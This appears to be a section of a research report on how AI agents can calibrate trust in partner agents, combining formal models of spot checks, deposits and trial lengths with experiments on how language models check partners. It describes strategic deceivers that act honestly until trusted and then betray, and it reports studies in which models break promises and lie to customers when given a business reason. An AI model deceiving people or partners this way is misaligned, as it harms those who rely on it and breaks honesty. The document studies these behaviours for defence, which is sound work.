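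Spot checks lengthen these delays. If the truster checks only a quarter of the interactions, 5.4 checks take about 21 interactions. It can cut the delay to about 12 interactions by checking every interaction while S is above zero and resuming spot checks once S returns to zero. This raises the share of an honest partner's work that the truster checks from 25% to only 31%.

An agent should respond to an alarm by lowering the stakes first, and end the relationship only if the bad results continue, since many alarms will be false. *Trust Between AI Agents* cites research showing that people give bad impressions more weight than good ones and that trust is easier to break than to repair, though language models may react differently to a late failure.

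No test of this kind helps against a deceiver that steals everything at once.

### A procedure for strategic partners

The truster should first make its threshold hard to predict. Suppose it checks every interaction until seven have been clean, then checks a quarter of the rest. A deceiver that works honestly seven times will then deceive it four times on average by the time it is caught. If the truster instead picks its threshold at random from 3 to 12, it does almost the same amount of checking, but after seven honest interactions there is only an even chance that it has stopped checking everything. If it hasn't, it catches the first deception. The average falls from 4 deceptions to 2.5, and the deceiver has to work honestly twelve times to bring it back to 4. This works only if the deceiver cannot tell a test from real work. If the real job is a hundred times larger than the tests, the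 deceiver can tell from its size that the truster has decided to trust it.

The truster should then keep each stake below what the partner would lose by stealing it. Suppose the partner earns a profit of 5 units on every job, regardless of the job's size, and again values the next job at 0.9 times the current one. The relationship is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 units to the partner, so it has no reason to steal less than 50. To entrust it with 100 units, the truster can ask for a deposit of 50 to cover the rest. If the truster could prove a theft only half the time, the deposit would have to be 100.

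Deposits reduced fraud in most of Lei and colleagues' simulations. A seller earned 4 units from an honest sale of a good product and 6 from selling a poor product as a good one. In a second market, sellers could add a guarantee backed by a deposit of 8 units. If a buyer's challenge showed that the product was not as described, the seller lost the deposit and the buyer received it, less a fee of 1. A seller who made a false guaranteed sale therefore lost 2 units overall if the buyer challenged it. By these figures, cheating on guaranteed sales is less profitable than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false ones. The average number of fraudulent sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, and both sellers and buyers earned more. But when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way, fraud was about as common with deposits as without them. There were only five runs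 per condition.

After trust begins, the truster should keep making spot checks at unpredictable times, at a rate of about p*, and reduce the stakes when the CUSUM test raises an alarm. It should also either keep the partner from knowing which job will be the last or hold back part of the payment until it has checked that job.

### When a longer trial does help

A longer trial can deter a strategic deceiver if honest work costs it something. It may have to buy real data to produce correct results, for example, or give up the chance to cheat someone else in the meantime. Suppose each honest interaction costs the deceiver 2 units, betrayal will bring it 100, and it values each later interaction at 0.9 of the one before. A trial of n interactions is worth sitting through only if

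100 × 0.9ⁿ > 2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9).

This holds up to n = 17, so a trial of 18 interactions keeps such deceivers away. In the running example, the truster would lose 18 units during the trial, only slightly less than the 20 it loses on average by trusting a stranger immediately. If the deceiver lost 10 units per interaction by working honestly, seven interactions would be enough. If the truster pays its partner well during the trial, the deceiver loses nothing by waiting, and no length of trial will deter it.

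The truster may also want a long trial because the work done in it is useful. Hua and Watson compare schedules in which deceivers betray immediately with schedules in which they wait until the stakes reach their maximum. If the truster loses more from a betrayal than even the most tempted deceiver gains, the truster does best when all deceivers betray at the start. If the truster loses less than even the least tempted deceiver gains, it does best when they wait as long as possible, since it benefits from their honest work until then.

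## What language-model agents do

An operator who uses a language model as the truster needs to know how much the model checks in practice, regardless of what the formulas recommend. *Trust Between AI Agents* uses puzzle games to measure this by how much agents are willing to give up for a check.

### An escape game with paid checks

Four agents must find a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows one part, which is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it sees which agents endorse an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents start each game with four coins and score whatever they have left if they escape, or nothing if they die.

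Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. The copies carry a summary of earlier games into the next one. Some models check a lot by temperament, so the experiment also runs each model with its memory wiped after every game and treats the difference as trust. The table shows the number of checks per game by the three copies together:

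| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. These are checks of the whole team, so they reflect trust in the other copies as well as in D. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checks by less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and still made almost six checks a game with a partner that had never been wrong.

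*Trust Between AI Agents* concludes that a single failure in the first game largely prevents the reduction in checking. Its figures support this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, which checked at least as much as they did without memory. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 kept more than two-thirds of their reduction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of it. The comparison is rough because the averages leave out games in which D was wrong, including the first game of the one-failure runs, when the agents had no record to go on.

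The models also differed in whom they checked after the failure. Multiplying the number of checks by the share aimed at D gives a rough estimate of how often each model checked D. GPT-5.1 checked D about 0.2 times a game without memory and 0.6 times after the failure, while its checks of the other copies fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6 checked D 1.2 times a game without memory and 0.5 times after the failure. It was more careful than it would have been with a reliable D, but it spread its checks across the whole team.

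### Late, clustered and spread failures

Other schedules had D fail two or three times in eleven games. The paper gives full figures for the two Claude models, again leaving out the games in which D was wrong:

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 12% | 2.2 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 25% | 2.2 | 25% |
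| 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 53% | 2.1 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.6 | 59% | 2.2 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 27% | 2.9 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.3 | 37% | 2.1 | 24% |

The agents had largely stopped checking before the failures in games 4 and 5, and both models then started checking more again. After two failures in a row at the start, the agents made no more checks than after two failures four games apart, but they aimed far more of their checks at D.

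*Trust Between AI Agents* treats the stronger reaction to clustered failures as a departure from counting evidence, since the spread failures are equal in number and one of them is more recent. But a truster that suspects its partner may change would also react more to a cluster. In the CUSUM test from the last section, with e = 0.1 and d = 0.5, two bad results in a row bring the total to 3.22, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.94. If three good results separate them, the total returns to zero before the second bad result and then reaches only 1.61. Suspicion based on this test would not last long, though, because six good results bring the total from 3.22 back to zero. Yet in games 9 to 11, after at least six correct answers in a row, Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at a D that had failed in the first two games.

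When D had a good record before the failures, some models aimed a smaller share of their last checks at it and others aimed a larger share. Moving the failures from games 1 and 2 to games 4 and 5 lowered the share from 55% to 39% for Opus, but raised it from 82% to 92% for GPT-5.1 and from 21% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the checking cost

The scores are average coins per agent per game, out of a possible four:

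| Games in which D was wrong | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 3.79 | 3.44 | 3.39 | 3.08 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 1.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.87 | 1.92 | 2.38 | 2.68 | 2.71 | 0.69 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.60 | 2.01 | 2.09 | 2.35 | 2.55 | 0.93 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.83 | 2.57 | 2.35 | 2.47 | 2.40 | 0.75 |
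| 1 and 5 | 2.92 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 1.03 |

GPT-5.1 came first and Gemini 2.5 Flash last on every schedule. The order of the other models depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, but it fell behind both Claude models when D failed twice early or at wide intervals.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did not do badly mainly because checks cost money. With a reliable D, its checks used up about 1.9 of each agent's four coins, so an agent that always escaped would have kept 2.1. The average was 0.86 because so many agents died waiting for someone to volunteer. Combining the survival rates with the causes of death, over all the schedules with failures, gives the following numbers per 100 agents in a game:

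| Model | Deaths from a wrong password | Deaths because nobody volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1 | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6 | 55.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had about four fewer deaths from wrong passwords than GPT-5.1 but 45 more from indecision. Indecision caused 99% of its deaths. Ignoring coins, its caution would have been worthwhile only if a death from a wrong password were about ten times as bad as a death from indecision.

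Misplaced trust can do more damage in some real work than in the game, where a volunteer can lose at most four coins. For a volunteer trying only to maximize its own score, a one-coin check makes sense only when the answer has more than a 25% chance of being wrong, and D was wrong in at most three of eleven games. In the running example, the loss is a hundred times the cost of an interaction, so a truster that checked as little as GPT-5.1 could lose heavily.

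The samples are small, with five runs of the game for each model when D was reliable and ten for each schedule of failures, so the differences between models are only descriptive. The six models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Most importantly for this question, D was not strategic. It failed on schedule whether or not the others trusted it, and it gained nothing from their trust. The schedule with failures in games 4 and 5 resembles a betrayal after a period of good conduct, but D did not choose when to fail, and it gave correct answers again afterwards.

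### Scenarios with a known best choice

The escape game shows how much models check, but not how much they should. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which the best choice, the one with the lowest expected cost, can be calculated. Each scenario has three decisions, and the prompt includes every probability and cost, so a program can find the best choice by working backwards from the last decision.

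In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12 units, respectively, while a backup that never fails costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software update may change how good the partner is at X.

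The first job succeeds 72% of the time, so delegating it has an expected loss of 1.12 units, which is less than the backup's price. The result also helps the truster decide whether to delegate the third job. After a success, delegating that job has an expected loss of 3.18, so the truster should delegate again. After a failure, the expected loss is 5.88, so the truster should pay 3.5 for the backup. The total expected cost is 6.63 if the truster delegates the first job and 7.54 if it uses the backup. Of that 0.91 difference, 0.23 comes from what the truster learns and the rest from the first job itself. The result of the second job should not affect the third decision, because skill at Y is not evidence of skill at X.

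Chu and Huang ran seven models once through each scenario:

| Model | All three choices optimal | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Best first choice when learning costs more now (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
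| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol acted optimally at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so a language model can do this kind of reasoning almost perfectly when it has the numbers. The scores of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B partly reflect formatting errors, because the program ended the scenario and counted an error whenever it could not read an answer.

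The two columns on tests come from the 74 scenarios with an optional test, described earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 cases where none was worth buying. In 17 of those 32 cases, neither test could have lowered later costs at all, but Sonnet still bought one in 15 of them. Most needless tests added little to the total cost. In one case, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 units and saved 0.046, which raised a total expected cost of about 10 units by 2.5%.

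Chu and Huang also gave each model 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence or in how the partner behaved. Sonnet changed its choice in exactly the pairs where it should have, but it made the best choice for both histories in only 31 pairs. In one pair, the truster should keep an ordinary contract after good work and switch to a performance contract after bad work. Sonnet chose the performance contract after good work. After bad work, it chose a guaranteed contract, which gave more protection than it needed. The measure of trust in the escape game would not detect this mistake, because it tracks how much a model's checking changes and not whether the final level is right.

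Some models also helped the wrong partner. In an assembly task, the truster could pay to improve one of two contributors, and Sonnet chose the weaker one. Help would raise the weaker contributor's success rate from 55% to 78% and the stronger one's from 69% to 85%. But the stronger one mattered more to the later work, so helping it led to a total expected cost of 12.4 units, compared with 14.3 for helping the weaker one.

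### Testing too much and learning too little

The last column of the table covers 15 scenarios in which the best first choice costs slightly more but produces evidence that lowers later costs. The earlier choice between one adviser's delivery route and both is one of them. Sonnet took the immediate saving in 14 of the 15, although it bought needless tests in almost every scenario that offered them.

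Seven of these 15 scenarios have a counterpart in which the agent can buy an audit that provides the same kind of evidence. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven counterparts and in none of the originals. It therefore bought evidence when it was sold separately, but did not divide the work in a way that would produce it.

Two crude habits would produce nearly all of these results: buying a test whenever one is offered, and otherwise choosing whatever is cheapest now. In the 74 scenarios with optional tests, Sonnet declined to test only five times. Its perfect score on audits may therefore reflect the first habit rather than a calculation of what the audit was worth. An operator that judged the model by how often it tested would think it careful. But a truster often judges a partner by ordinary small jobs, and Sonnet seems to overlook what these can reveal.

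Giving the models better estimates of the partner did not reliably improve their decisions. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, given the results so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but made three new mistakes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five new mistakes. Much of the difficulty is turning a probability into a decision. An ordinary program can do this calculation for the model, as in the earlier experiment with two helpers.

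### How often language models deceive

The truster also needs an estimate of how often its partner deceives, and several experiments have produced figures that look suitable. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games from economics. Each model saw every player's public promise, including its own, and then chose its action in private. Averaged over models and games, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of their choices.

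The researchers had assigned the promises, so a model that broke one was not going back on its own word. In a companion experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had models make their own. Five copies of a model played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round they planned privately, announced what they would do, and then acted. The share of announcements they broke was as follows:

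| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering for a costly task | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Paying into a common fund | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Work limited by the least effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The customer-service experiment in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* is closer to ordinary work. It tested 18 models on 64 cases in which the company owed the customer something, at three levels of initial customer trust. When models had a business reason to deny the claim but no instruction to lie, they lied in about 24% of cases on average. Averages for individual models ranged from zero for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.2 to 53% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without the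 business reason, no reported model lied in more than 2.1% of cases. With an explicit instruction to deceive, the average was 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 87% with that instruction, compared with 12.5% when it had only the business reason, while GPT-5.5 still never lied.

### Why a pooled rate is not one partner's d

The 24% average combines the share of deceivers with the rate at which they deceive. Six of the 18 models lied in less than 4% of cases, and the other twelve lied in 36% on average. If a truster picks one of the 18 at random, watches it handle ten cases, and uses 24% as d, it will expect about a 6% chance that the model never lies, assuming the cases are independent. The chance is 33% when calculated from each model's own rate, and more than nine in ten of the partners that never lie would be from the six models that seldom do. The truster would do better to treat the population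 as two types, with the share of deceivers, π, at about 0.67 and their deception rate, d, at about 0.36.

How often a single model breaks its promises depends on the task. Llama 4 Maverick broke 10% of its promises in the fishing game and 99% in the bar game. To reach a 5% error level, a truster would need 29 interactions without a broken promise at the lower rate and one at the higher rate.

The rate can also change as the relationship goes on. In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round, 6% of the time in the second, and between 12% and 28% of the time after that. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% from the fourth. A truster that measured d only in the first round would be far too suspicious of Claude and too lenient with GPT-5.2.

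Some broken promises do no harm. In the restaurant game, each player earns 3 units if all five order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their promises about equally often, but with different results. The copies of GPT-5.2 ordered expensive dishes and earned 2 each. The copies of Llama mostly announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, and earned almost 3 each. A partner like Llama would have a very high d but cause hardly any loss.

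The way researchers count can also distort the measured rate of promise-breaking. In the one-shot games, Shi and colleagues asked each model five times and recorded the most common answer. If there are two options, a model that breaks a promise 20% of the time has only a 6% chance of being recorded as a promise-breaker, while one that breaks it 60% of the time has a 68% chance. This method suits a comparison of models, but an agent deciding whether to trust another needs the rate for single interactions.

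Finally, a truster may not catch every lie. Among the eleven models that lied most in the customer-service experiment, the lying rate stayed near 38% regardless of the customer's initial trust. The simulated customer checked claims less when it was trusting, and it caught 72% of lies when its initial trust was low and 32% when it was high. With a partner that lies 38% of the time, a truster needs seven interactions without a detected lie for a 5% error level if it catches every lie, ten if it catches 72%, and 24 if it catches 32%. A truster that checks less during the trial therefore needs a much longer trial.

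Shi and colleagues warn in *When Agents Lie* against citing their rates as estimates for deployed systems. An operator can use such figures to see how widely d varies, then measure d for its own partners and tasks.

### What an operator can measure before deployment

To use the escape game's method, an operator needs only a check that costs something, a scripted partner and a copy of the model without memory. The operator can then measure how far the model reduces checking when a partner is reliable, how it reacts to a failure, and whether it then distrusts only the partner that failed or all partners. To judge whether the level of checking is right, the operator can write scenarios in the style of Chu and Huang with its own estimates of π, d, c and L. Some of these scenarios should include evidence that comes from the work itself. The operator should count the model's mistakes and also add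 up their extra expected cost, since many are trivial.

A study of how many interactions a model needs should also test whether the model uses a partner's record at all. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five past rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. They trained the models to answer new questions with the peers' help, then switched the peers' roles so that the one with the good record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have lost most of its accuracy. On mathematics questions with only the peers' answers visible, Qwen 2.5-3B fell only from 73% to 62%, and a Llama model of the same size improved. Results were better when the model had to assess the peers from the record alone before it saw the new question. On programming questions, this raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 50%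 to 76%.

How much a model says it trusts a partner is a poor guide to how it behaves. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared models' answers to a psychological questionnaire with how readily they invested money with a partner or let the partner persuade them. The correlation ranged from weak to strongly negative. The models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, are now old, but an operator would still need new evidence that a questionnaire predicts behavior before relying on it.

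To estimate how the partner will behave, the operator can run the model it expects to deal with on its own tasks, with the incentives the partner will actually have, and record the results separately for each kind of task and for early and late interactions. A model that tells no lies in testing may still lie sometimes. GPT-5.5 told no lies in 64 cases, which by the rule of three is compatible with a deception rate of up to about 5%. Repeating the same cases at three levels of trust adds less evidence than new cases would.

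### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments varied the number of interactions before a commitment and then measured false trust, false distrust and delay together. In the escape game, agents could check D in every game and never had to commit to it. They also could not reject or replace it, so distrust showed up only as extra checks and hesitation. Chu and Huang's scenarios allow commitment and replacement, but they end after three decisions, and the prompt supplies the probabilities that a real truster would have to estimate. A model that does well when given π and d may do badly when it has to infer them from a short record.

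Partners that adapt to the truster are even rarer in this research. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 150 agents finding their way around New York among 100 others that tried to lure them past billboards. The agents could not tell which group another agent belonged to. Both groups adapted over ten rounds of training. The most successful version of the navigators reached its destination 57.3% of the time. A different version was lured least often, but it still passed a billboard in 70.7% of journeys. The navigators refused more than 90% of the deceivers' direct suggestions, but many ended up at a billboard later. Repetition may be part of the reason, since an agent that refuses nine suggestions in ten has a 28% chance of refusing twelve in a row.

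The simulation used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and its deceivers wanted to divert the navigators from the first meeting onward, rather than build up a clean record and then exploit it. No one has measured how long a current model would keep checking a partner that did build up such a record, or whether it would still make spot checks after deciding to trust that partner.
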